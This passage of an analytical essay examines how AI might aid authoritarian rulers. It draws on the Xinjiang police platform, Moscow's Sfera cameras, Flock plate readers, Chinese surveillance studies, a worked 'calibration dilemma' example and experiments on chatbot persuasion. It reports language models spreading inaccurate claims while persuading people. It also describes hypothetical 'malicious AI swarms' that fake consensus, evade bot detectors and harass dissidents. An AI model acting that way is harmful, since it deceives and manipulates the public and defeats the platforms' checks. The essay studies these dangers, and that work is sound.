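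The national identity number linked all these records to one person. The platform could then detect when someone used a phone or an identity card registered to somebody else, or when the person buying petrol was not the car's owner. It also tracked relationships, so a person could come under suspicion because a relative had left the country or opened a new phone account.

The interpretation was much cruder. Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the platform appeared to run on simple "if this, then that" conditions, although the Chinese authorities advertised a sophisticated system that picked out terrorists "with precision". The app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Avoiding the front door and not socialising with neighbours also counted as signs of trouble. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) also report in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that simple rules, not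 machine-learning predictions, determined who was detained, although the cameras used advanced image recognition.

An electricity alert shows how the steps fitted together. When a meter recorded unusual power use, the platform matched it to a resident and sent an officer an "investigative mission" with the dates and readings. The officer went to find out why and picked a reason from a menu that included a new appliance, building work, farming and tools with no reasonable domestic use. If there was no explanation, the officer could mark the resident as suspicious and ask for a deeper police investigation. This resembles the check that Bertram expects would expose people hiding in a basement. It needed no language model, though it did need an officer for every alert.

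Machines also took over some of the enforcement. A man Human Rights Watch calls Alim spent several weeks in police detention and could move freely for a week after his release. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and police took him to a station and told him to avoid public places. After he set off a second alarm at a checkpoint, he stayed at home for weeks. Police could confine him with a list and a scanner instead of following him, though they still had to respond to the alarms.

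The platform therefore saved labour at some stages and created a lot of it at others. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials from government agencies, state companies and public institutions to visit and watch residents, or one for every 65 Turkic Muslims in the region, not counting the police. The comparison with the Stasi is loose, because these officials had other duties and may not all have served at the same time. But the work was heavy, and one official complained that colleagues' eyes were "so tired and reddened".

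The app also helped superiors watch the officials by scoring them on their tasks and logging their location whenever they submitted a report. The penalties for failure could be severe, since the same campaign detained officials it considered disloyal. This monitoring would be useful to a ruler who worries about officers refusing orders, although the officers still had to carry out the work.

The evidence is old for such a fast-changing technology. Human Rights Watch expected that the authorities might automate more of the data collection, and Sania and colleagues list the platform among the systems still expanding. A language model could now replace the simple rules and read officers' written reports and residents' messages. The 2017 app provides no evidence that the police have done this, or that it would reduce the number of home visits.

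### Cameras in Moscow and the United States

The platform is one of six systems that Sania and colleagues compared, following each from first idea to present use. The others are police face-recognition vans in Britain, a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam, the Israeli military's Lavender system for identifying militants, a face-recognition payment system in the Moscow metro, and licence-plate cameras from the American company Flock Safety. The researchers drew on leaked files, procurement notices, audits and news investigations, most of which they examined in July and August 2025.

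Features that help authoritarian rule, such as joined-up databases and weak oversight, appeared in democracies as well as autocracies. The study cannot establish how common these features are. It covers only six systems, chosen partly because enough public information about them existed in English, and it leaves features that might restrain abuse for later work. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, notes that information control and pre-emptive punishment feature in the Chinese and Russian systems, while safeguards that exist mainly on paper are more of a concern in the American and Israeli ones.

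Two of the six show what can happen between interpreting and acting, when a human is supposed to check the machine. That check takes a lot of labour only if it is done seriously. The Israeli military states that analysts review Lavender's targets against international law. Investigative reports describe analysts who spent about 20 seconds confirming that a target was male, although the system had an error margin of about 10%. Amsterdam, by contrast, tested its fraud model, found that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often and worked worse than the existing procedure, and shut it down.

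#### Sfera in the Moscow metro

Moscow's Sfera system has done part of the work once done by secret police officers searching for people from photographs. Officials introduced it as a quicker way to pay fares. Cameras collect passengers' faces, and links to passport, local-government and public-service databases help identify them. The software only compares faces with those of people the authorities already want to find, and police then detain those it matches.

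By 2022 police had detained 141 Moscow residents over protests after Sfera identified them. Many past protesters also told journalists that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, though they had not protested again. A 2022 Russian law limits how organisations handle biometric data but exempts law enforcement and the intelligence services.

These 141 people are a small number in a city of some 13 million, though others may have stayed at home for fear of being among them. The police already knew whom they wanted, so Sfera did not have to determine what anyone thought. It found those people in a crowd that no team of officers could have searched face by face.

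#### Flock's licence-plate readers

Flock's camera network records cars instead of faces, and no single authority runs it. Police departments use the cameras, but so do businesses, homeowners' associations and private citizens, who own the data they collect. The company says on its website that it operates in more than 6,000 American cities, but this is a marketing claim that needs independent confirmation.

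Software reads each license plate, and officers can use state and national databases, including the FBI's National Crime Information Center, to link it to a person or an alert. Researchers and courts have repeatedly found errors and outdated entries in such databases, so police can pursue the wrong person even when the software reads the plate correctly.

An officer can search for a licence plate and see where cameras recorded it. This used to require following the car or going through hours of video. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. Officers have to enter a reason for each search, but investigations found many entries too vague for an auditor to tell whether the search was proper.

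Local police have also run searches for federal agents or shared data with them informally, which let the agents get round state laws that restrict the use of plate data. Sania and colleagues say that Flock has no way to detect when a user abuses the system. The company, its customers and the police share responsibility for the network, so no single office can switch it off or answer for all of it. More technical detail is public about the Xinjiang platform than about Flock's.

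These findings show officers searching for particular cars, not an AI system that studies every driver's movements and chooses suspects by itself. Ball expects plate readers combined with advanced AI to make it easier to pursue protesters, but this is part of a scenario about the near future.

### What US agencies buy

US agencies also buy much of their data. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it bought phone location records from brokers. Its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search the American part of those records. In January 2024 Wyden published a letter in which the National Security Agency confirmed buying records of internet connections, including some between computers inside the United States. These records show the time and addresses of a connection but not its content.

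A panel advising the Director of National Intelligence found that commercial data covers nearly everyone and can be as sensitive as information that agencies could once obtain only by targeting a particular person, if at all. In its report, which the government declassified in June 2023, the panel recommended that agencies catalogue the data they were buying. Buying data spares an agency the labour of collecting it. Whether it also removes the need for a warrant is legally disputed.

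There is less public evidence about what AI then does with the data. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, software to help officials choose whom to deport and track who has left. The contract shows what ICE wanted to buy, but not how accurate the software is. In July 2026 Bernard described tools for identifying deportation targets as still in development.

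Software has not removed the need for officers to make arrests. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced that ICE had grown from 10,000 to more than 22,000 officers and agents in about a year. The government was expanding deportation and would have needed more officers in any case, but better lists of targets are of little use to an agency without enough people to act on them.

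In Ball's protest scenario, language models also advise the police on whom to seize and where to find them, which goes well beyond these purchases. He bases his warning on conversations with police, former intelligence agents and people at AI companies. He is probably right that existing models could do much of the reading. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, told him that liberal rights survive for now only through "the good fortune of incompetence".

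But to turn these parts into a working system, the agencies would still have to join databases that different offices built for different purposes, correct the errors in them and train officers to use the results. That takes money and time more than new inventions. The Xinjiang police had done this by 2017 with far cruder software and 200,000 officials going door to door.

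## Whether surveillance keeps rulers in power

A list of suspects helps a ruler only if the police can use it to stop a revolt. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) explains why rulers prefer to act before a revolt starts. Crushing a protest is harder once it has begun, and may fail if soldiers refuse orders, as they did in Romania. Arresting the organisers a week earlier takes a few police officers and attracts far less attention.

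Nearly all the good evidence on whether surveillance helps rulers stay in power comes from China, where local governments acquired surveillance systems at different times, so researchers can compare places with and without them. They measure protests, arrests and spending, but cannot measure whether surveillance has kept the Communist Party in power, because the party rules every place they compare.

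### Protest and facial recognition

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined nearly three million Chinese government purchase contracts with news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. It compared prefectures, the level of government between counties and provinces.

The police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely figures vary around their average), purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

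It was harder to establish whether the software then reduced unrest. The police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects the likelihood of unrest but is outside the police's control. They used a statistical procedure to search 18 weather measures for the combinations that best predicted unrest, especially on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already owned more facial recognition.

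A one-standard-deviation increase in a prefecture's facial recognition reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by about a quarter. The same increase in a combined measure of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras reduced it by more than half, though cameras alone had no detectable effect. Facial recognition bought by public bodies such as banks, hospitals and schools also made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that the result only reflects better government in prefectures that buy new technology.

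Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after they bought the software, and gave more of their new recruits desk jobs. The software seems to have replaced some patrol officers, whereas surveillance in Xinjiang created a lot of work for officials.

The estimate for facial recognition alone is imprecise. It is statistically significant at the 5% level in two of the four versions of the calculation, and only at the looser 10% level in the other two. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests. The rest were demands and threats, such as calls for a change of policy or a threatened boycott. The results were similar for each type of event.

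In the study's combined estimates for facial recognition and cameras, prefectures with more of both had more unrest in average weather, and less only when the weather was clearly worse than average. The police may have equipped themselves where they expected trouble. The study is therefore better evidence that surveillance dampens a surge of unrest than that it lowers the total.

Beraja and colleagues find that repression in China helped to pay for better technology. Two years after its first police contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly 49%. Many of these were for commercial customers. The researchers do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

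*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense, but cameras alone had no reliable effect on a city's total. Cameras reduced protests within about 200 metres of the most heavily watched places, though some protesters seem to have moved a few streets away. The citywide result for facial recognition is a correlation, and the cities that bought the software may have differed in other ways that affected protests.

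### From welfare to arrests

A ruler can also respond to discontent by spending money on the public. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that surveillance makes this less necessary. Most discontented people are moderates, whom better pensions or healthcare might satisfy. A few are radicals, who organise the others and would be expensive to win over. A ruler who cannot tell the two groups apart has to spend on everyone. Surveillance helps the ruler identify and arrest the radicals, and then spend less on the rest.

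Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance programme run by China's police. Its first phase, which about 40 prefectures had completed by 2005, built population databases, internet monitoring tools and identity-card scanners in hotels and stations. If a blacklisted person booked a ticket to Beijing to present a petition, the system alerted local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase installed street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared how arrests and spending changed in counties with and without these systems.

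After the first phase, counties with the system spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security than they otherwise would have. The range comes from two statistical methods that tend to err in opposite directions. Welfare spending still grew in these counties, but by about 31 million yuan less per county than elsewhere, and agricultural spending grew by about 10 million yuan less. Education spending showed no clear change. The total shortfall was about 60% larger than the extra security spending, so officials were not just moving money from one budget to another.

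In the second phase, counties with the new cameras had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, compared with an average of 0.13 across all counties. Xu calls this almost a doubling. Across 660 counties, that would be only about 60 more known prisoners a year, although the counts come from lists compiled by human rights groups, which must have missed some cases. Hospital beds and harvests also increased less in these counties. The harvests are weak evidence that the government reduced its support, because counties chosen for city cameras may have been losing farmland anyway.

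The difference in prisoner numbers had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police might already have arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents might have learned to hide. The first would be good for the government and the second bad, but the data cannot distinguish between them.

Xu did not measure protest, so his study is better evidence of what officials do with surveillance than of whether it protects them. Most of the systems he studied were also much simpler than today's. But his finding matters even if no government was in danger, because people under surveillance lost some of the benefits that officials had used to keep them content.

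### The calibration dilemma

Recognising a known face in a crowd is easier than predicting who will organise the next protest. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that prediction leaves every autocrat with a "calibration dilemma". A prediction system gives each person a score, and the government has to decide how high a score makes someone a suspect. If the threshold is low, the police punish many harmless people, whose anger may spread to their friends and families, but if it is high, real opponents escape. Anastasopoulos and Lian think better software cannot remove this choice, because serious opponents are rare, people adapt to surveillance, and officials manipulate the figures.

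Suppose that 1,000 organisers live among 10 million people, and that a test is right 99% of the time about organisers and about everyone else:

- The test flags 990 of the 1,000 organisers and misses 10.
- It wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,999,000 people, which is 99,990 false positives.
- It therefore flags 100,980 people in total, of whom 0.98% are organisers.

The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the proportion of organisers in the population, *s* the proportion of organisers whom the test catches, and *f* the proportion of harmless people whom it wrongly flags, then:

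Proportion of flagged people who are organisers = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is only 0.0001, so even a small *f* produces far more false positives than true positives. The government can change the threshold to reduce one type of error, but this increases the other. The middle row below is the example above, and the other two rows use invented error rates to show the trade-off.

| Threshold | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Harmless people flagged | Organisers as a share of those flagged |
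|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 99.9%, wrongly flags 5%) | 999 | 1 | 499,950 | 0.2% |
| Middle (catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%) | 990 | 10 | 99,990 | 1% |
| High (catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.01%) | 500 | 500 | About 1,000 | 33% |

A second test that is also 99% accurate, and makes its mistakes independently of the first, would keep about 980 of the 990 organisers on the list and only about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless people. Roughly half of those still on the list would be organisers. A third such test would leave about 970 organisers and ten harmless people.

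But the two tests are probably not independent. A human rights lawyer, a journalist and a dissident's sister may all talk to organisers and use encrypted apps, so a program that examines their contacts and one that reads their messages are both more likely to flag them. If the second test wrongly flags 20% of the harmless people already on the list, instead of 1%, about 20,000 of them remain and fewer than 5% of the suspects are organisers. Rereading the same messages with a better language model does not solve this, because the evidence is still misleading. A careful organiser who leaves the phone at home may escape both tests.

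Even so, a list on which only about 1% of the people are organisers is useful to the police, who would find only one organiser in every 10,000 people if they picked at random. In a country of 10 million, a secret service as large relative to the population as the Stasi would have more than 170,000 staff and informants, enough to assign at least one to watch each person on the list. But if the government arrested everyone on it, it would arrest about 100 harmless people for each organiser.

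The result also depends on how many people the government is looking for. If it wants to find 100,000 people who sympathise with the opposition, instead of 1,000 organisers, about half the people the same test flags will be correctly identified. Prediction is therefore least reliable against small conspiracies. It is also less necessary after a protest, when phone records may already have narrowed the suspects to the few thousand people who were nearby.

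### Why a regime might tolerate the errors

Surveillance can frighten people even when it is inaccurate. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that it can discourage people from speaking, and they urge democracy activists to challenge the "panopticon bluff", named after a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Rutgers University's *China Calendar* (2022) reports a later experiment by Xu in which digital surveillance and surveillance by people both deterred political participation. Xu expects digital surveillance to spread with little resistance because people find it less intrusive.

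Surveillance does need some accuracy to deter people, since obedience offers no protection if the police punish people at random. The test in the example is accurate enough. Although about 99% of the people it flags are harmless, an organiser has a 99% chance of being flagged and a harmless person has a 1% chance, so staying out of politics is still much safer. The false positives do create work for the police and may cause a backlash.

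The fear that surveillance creates may also fade. Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that monitoring at first makes people in China follow everyday rules more closely, but that they get used to it and reassess how risky disobedience is. A government would then have to keep punishing people to maintain the effect.

AI also makes it easy to check suspects a second time, although the repeated mistakes described above limit how much this helps. But a government can use different thresholds for different punishments. It could imprison only the people with the highest scores, and telephone the others or stop them from buying a train ticket for a week. Wrongly blocking a journey will cause less anger than wrongly imprisoning someone. I think this is the best answer to the calibration dilemma, although thousands of small punishments could still cause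 widespread resentment.

A regime may also not mind punishing harmless people, as in Xinjiang, but the authorities there were repressing a minority that makes up about 1% of China's population. Treating the majority the same way would be more dangerous for the government, because it depends on the majority for workers, soldiers and police.

### The protests of November 2022

The end of China's zero-Covid policy tested both sides of this argument. For nearly three years the government had tried to stop every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. According to Liu's *Digital Governance, Dataveillance, and Participatory Panopticon*, data tracking became more important than cameras during this period, members of the public took a larger part in the monitoring, and the authorities used surveillance more for prediction and prevention.

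Local officials sometimes used the health code system against protesters. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou gave red codes, which were supposed to mark an infection risk, to more than 1,300 customers of rural banks that had frozen their savings. Many had planned to protest. After a national outcry, the city punished five officials. The customers still protested in Zhengzhou in July.

In late November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. Many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had delayed the rescue. Protests followed in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and some protesters in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to resign. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no forbidden words to look for. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the Covid rules.

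Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as an example of "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens its control until there is a backlash and then suddenly loosens it. The protests show that extensive surveillance could not prevent people in several cities from demonstrating at almost the same time. There had also been warning signs. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, point out that opposition to the lockdowns had been growing across the country for months.

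The example fits the calibration dilemma less well. A lockdown confined whole districts, whether or not anyone had marked the residents as dangerous, so most of the anger was about a blanket policy rather than false positives. The red codes in Zhengzhou are a closer match, although officials chose those targets deliberately. The protests were also only one reason the policy changed. The government had begun to relax some rules on 11 November, infections were at record levels, and the economy was weak.

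Surveillance may have been more useful once the protests had begun. Police filled the streets where people had gathered and searched the phones of passers-by. Protesters told journalists that officers had phoned them to ask where they had been. The street protests mostly ended within days, but the government was also giving up the policy that had caused them, so the police's contribution cannot be determined. Xi stayed in power, but Xu's theory suggests that surveillance should have made concessions unnecessary, which would have let the government keep its policy for longer.

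Carrozza and colleagues cite the China Dissent Monitor, a project that records public protests, as evidence that protests have continued to increase. This is consistent with the findings on facial recognition, since unrest could rise nationally but rise less where the police are better equipped. Many of the protests are about unpaid wages, land seizures or pollution, and these protesters are not necessarily trying to overthrow the party.

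Carrozza and colleagues think that leaders who are still dismantling a democracy may benefit most from AI surveillance, because they can buy systems that China spent decades developing. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), a study of technology transfers by the Chinese company Huawei, found that the effects depended on the recipient country's existing political institutions.

### What people and officials conceal

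Rulers also need to know how much support they have. In a democracy they can learn this from elections and a critical press, but people who fear punishment hide their opinions. Surveillance is meant to uncover these opinions, but Xu recognises that the arrests it makes possible could lead people to hide even more. He thinks this gives governments a reason to keep much of their repression out of sight. But repression that nobody knows about cannot frighten anyone, so a ruler who wants both fear and honest information has to accept less of each.

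AI that tracks behaviour has an advantage over an official who asks questions, because behaviour is harder to fake than an answer. A person can praise the government in an interview while phone records show regular visits to a banned church. But people also adapt to being watched, and Anastasopoulos and Lian describe Chinese citizens wearing masks, writing in code and moving from public posts to private chats. Someone who has never discussed a political opinion may leave no record of it, and Amodei's forecast that AI could identify such people concerns systems much more powerful than today's. A quiet population can therefore look loyal until an event such as a fire or a failed rally reveals how many people share a grievance.

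Officials have their own reasons to hide bad news. *Under Watchful Eyes*, an article from the Social Science Research Council, describes a ten-point penalty system for neighbourhood surveillance agents in China. An agent loses one point for failing to keep records of patrols, but two to five for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action. The article finds that complaints are less likely where there are more agents. The agents may be solving people's problems, but they may also be persuading people to keep quiet.

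The Chinese government has responded by monitoring its agents too. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes research by Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, using 51,611 government contracts. Cities now make many neighbourhood workers carry phones that track their location and upload live photographs to prove that they are on patrol. Zhang found that protests fell in cities that monitored their workers this way, and he argues that the government has solved the problem of agents who neglect their duties. That is probably too strong, because an agent whose phone proves he was outside a flat can still misreport what the people inside said.

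Software could instead send residents' messages straight to the capital, so that local officials couldn't alter them. This would remove one source of false reports, but the people who build the system and set its thresholds would still have to report on how well it works. Since March 2022 China has required large online platforms to register details of their recommendation algorithms and assess the risks themselves. A company that admits a problem may face a security review, so it has much the same reason to hide problems as a neighbourhood agent does.

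Beraja and colleagues cite research suggesting that news of local unrest helps China's central government discover what local officials have hidden from it. If surveillance prevented every demonstration over unpaid wages, the government would lose one of the few sources of information that those officials cannot alter.

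## What automated propaganda can do to public opinion

Surveillance helps a ruler find discontented people. Propaganda might leave fewer of them to find, or keep them from acting. It can do this in four ways:

- Changing beliefs. The government convinces people that its policies are good or that its critics are wrong.
- Distracting. It draws attention to other subjects until people lose interest in a grievance.
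- Flooding or censoring. It buries rival sources under other material, or removes them.
- Isolating dissenters. It makes people who oppose the government think that hardly anyone agrees with them.

Only changing beliefs requires the government to win a political argument. A distracted person may still think the mayor is corrupt, and someone who never sees a report of a riot has nothing to accept or reject. Isolating dissenters depends on what they believe their neighbours think, and they can hold that belief while detesting the government. Most experiments measure changes in belief, although governments may get more use from distracting people, hiding news and isolating dissenters.

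### Distraction in China

Journalists and academics long believed that the Chinese government employed up to two million people to pose as ordinary citizens online and argue with its critics. These commenters were known as the "50-cent party", after the fee they supposedly earned for each post. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in south-eastern China. Many of the emails reported completed assignments, and King, Pan and Roberts extracted 43,757 fabricated posts from them for *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017).

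More than 200 government offices, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court, had written nearly all of these posts. King and colleagues found no sign that anyone earned 50 cents, or any extra pay, for writing them. About 80% of the posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and another 14% were uncontroversial praise or suggestions. In a random sample of 200, none argued with a critic or taunted a foreign country. By contrast, 65% of the posts that social media users accused of coming from the 50-cent party were arguments or taunts, and only 5% were cheerleading.

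The posts came in bursts. On the evening of riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, the district reported creating hundreds of posts about subjects such as local economic development and Xi Jinping's "China Dream" slogan. Another 3,500 on assorted topics followed a railway explosion in Ürümqi. The largest burst, of more than 18,000, came around Tomb Sweeping Day, a holiday that has often drawn protests.

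King and colleagues concluded that the government wanted to divert attention from anything that might bring a crowd onto the streets. Chinese censors had a similar aim at the time, since they tolerated a lot of criticism of officials but stopped discussions that could lead to collective action. Extrapolating from Zhanggong to the whole country, King and colleagues estimated that officials wrote about 448 million such posts a year. A state-owned newspaper responded to an early version of the article with an editorial that appeared to admit the practice. The bursts are good evidence of what the government intended, but not of how many readers it distracted.

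King and colleagues also checked whether bots had written any of the posts and found strong evidence that people had written them all. A language model could now write 448 million posts a year for about $18,000, assuming 100 tokens per post and the output price of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheap model used in the earlier calculation about reading a country's speech. Someone would still have to run the accounts. China managed without AI because it had enough officials to do the work, so the saving may matter more to a government that has far fewer.

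### How much a conversation changes minds

Language models are good at writing the persuasive text a government needs to change beliefs. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments that tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The models argued for one side of each of 707 issues, and the researchers compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

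In the last experiment, the versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 moved opinions about 9 to 12 points relative to the control group. Much of this effect came from conversation. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more so.

Giving the model personal information about the participant, one of the techniques people fear most, added only 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better than asking it to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. A model told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible.

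The researchers also trained a second program, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which of a dozen possible replies would change the participant's mind most. Using it raised a small free model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9. That is roughly level with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so a government would not need a leading AI company to reach this level of persuasion.

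The models tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

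The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce more claims gets more of them wrong. This would suit a dishonest government, which could use the large number of claims without caring about the errors.

#### Against the best human persuaders

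These experiments did not establish whether AI persuades better than the skilled people a government could already hire. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Three of the experiments covered ten British policy issues, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Participants were not told whether their partner was human.

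The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Some later had two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
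|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment. By that measure, they had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching. No individual persuader reliably beat the AI. Among participants who first opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the different groups of humans.

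The AI won by writing more. It replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants could barely tell which claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

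In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. So the AI could change what people did, although giving away a small bonus is easy.

#### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments, participants kept 36% to 42% of the shift after a month. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

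Those two results suggest that most of a conversation's effect fades within weeks but a little of it lasts, though the experiments differed too much to plot on one curve. A small lasting effect could still matter to a government that can talk to people every day. If each monthly conversation left a permanent shift of 1.9 points and the shifts added up, opinions would move by about 23 points in a year. If hearing the same case again had no further effect, the total shift would stay at 1.9 points. Nobody has yet tested which is closer to the truth.

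### What the trials leave out

The participants were paid online survey workers. Outside an experiment, people can stop reading when an argument bores them. It is unclear how many would choose to spend 14 minutes reading dense political arguments from a chatbot, and those who would are probably more interested in politics than most.

Participants also heard only one side. In real politics, people may see an opposing message later the same day, or ask a friend about what they have read. The effects of two equally persuasive chatbots on opposite sides might largely cancel out. The experiments therefore measure how persuasive an AI can be when it has someone's full attention and no competition.

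The issues were milder than those that decide whether a regime survives. In the first 2025 experiment, the researchers chose policies with moderate public support so that opinions could move in either direction. A British adult risks nothing by changing their mind about a tax. It is harder to convince a father that the police were right to arrest his son, because he has better evidence than the chatbot. People can also check some official claims against their own lives, for example by going to buy food that the government says is plentiful.

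Some of these differences may make the trials understate how persuasive AI could be. The participants had never used the chatbot, and people may trust an assistant more after using it for years. A government could also repeat the conversation and choose when to have it. The trials establish that AI can produce very persuasive text at little cost, but whether a government can get people to read it is a harder question.

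### Making dissenters feel alone

A government that wants its opponents to feel alone needs a supply of people who convincingly appear to support it. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why this could matter. In his example, each of 100 people in a square will riot if enough others do. One will start alone, another will join if one person has started, a third if two have, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. But if the second person wrongly thinks that nobody has started, only the first person riots, even though everyone is as angry as before.

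Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, fear that AI could create this kind of misunderstanding on a large scale. In the article, which Science published in 2026, a malicious swarm is a group of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) with five abilities:

1. They keep their identities and memories over time.
2. They pursue a common goal but vary what they write.
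3. They adjust to how people and platforms respond.
4. They need very little human supervision.
5. They can work on several platforms.

A swarm of AI agents could join many separate online communities, learn how people in each one talk, and gradually introduce the same opinion in all of them. Members who saw apparently independent people agree might take this as evidence that most of the country agreed. Older bot detectors look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, so agents that used different slang and posted at different times could escape them. The agents could also pose as an angry public and harass a journalist or dissident until the target stopped writing.

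No documented campaign has yet combined these abilities. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), an analysis of the danger to African countries, finds that the components are emerging but that wide use of fully autonomous swarms is unproven. It distinguishes swarms from sets of fake personas that human operators still largely direct. Schroeder and colleagues likewise treat the political damage as a possibility that depends on how platforms rank and moderate posts. They expect platforms to resist the worst of the damage, since users who think they are surrounded by machines may leave.

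A government that controls its platforms doesn't have to worry about their bot detectors. It can also use cruder methods, such as inflating the number of "likes" on an official post or hiding the number on a critical one. But it controls only what people see on a screen. Control of the Romanian press and broadcasting didn't help Ceauşescu's government in 1989 once people in the Bucharest crowd could hear each other booing.

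### What states have done so far

Before generative AI, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran thousands of fake American accounts on Twitter during the 2016 presential election. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of its posts, and that researchers could not detect an effect on opinions or turnout. The agency may also have wanted to spread distrust, which is harder to measure. Even so, its main difficulty seems to have been reaching enough people, and better writing would have helped little with that.

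States have since adopted AI mainly to save work. SEE Check, a fact-checking network in south-eastern Europe, describes state-backed campaigns, including Russian ones, that use AI to write faster, translate material and flood websites. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had stopped five covert operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that were using its models, and that it had found no sign that AI had meaningfully enlarged their audiences. Those operations used models much weaker than today's. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite reports of covert operations that now use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public, which is closer to the method that worked in the experiments.

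Flooding the public with propaganda can succeed even when nobody believes it. Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) describes synthetic text, images and video as common across most social media, now that generative AI makes them so easy to produce. A true report of a massacre may then be hard to find among invented ones, or easy to dismiss as another invention. In an eight-country survey that the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* cites, 84% of people were already concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some propagandists may welcome being exposed, because it gives people another reason to doubt what they read.

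A government that owns the platform can delete the report instead of flooding the platform with other posts, so flooding is most useful to it abroad or on foreign services that its citizens still manage to reach.

### State media inside chatbots

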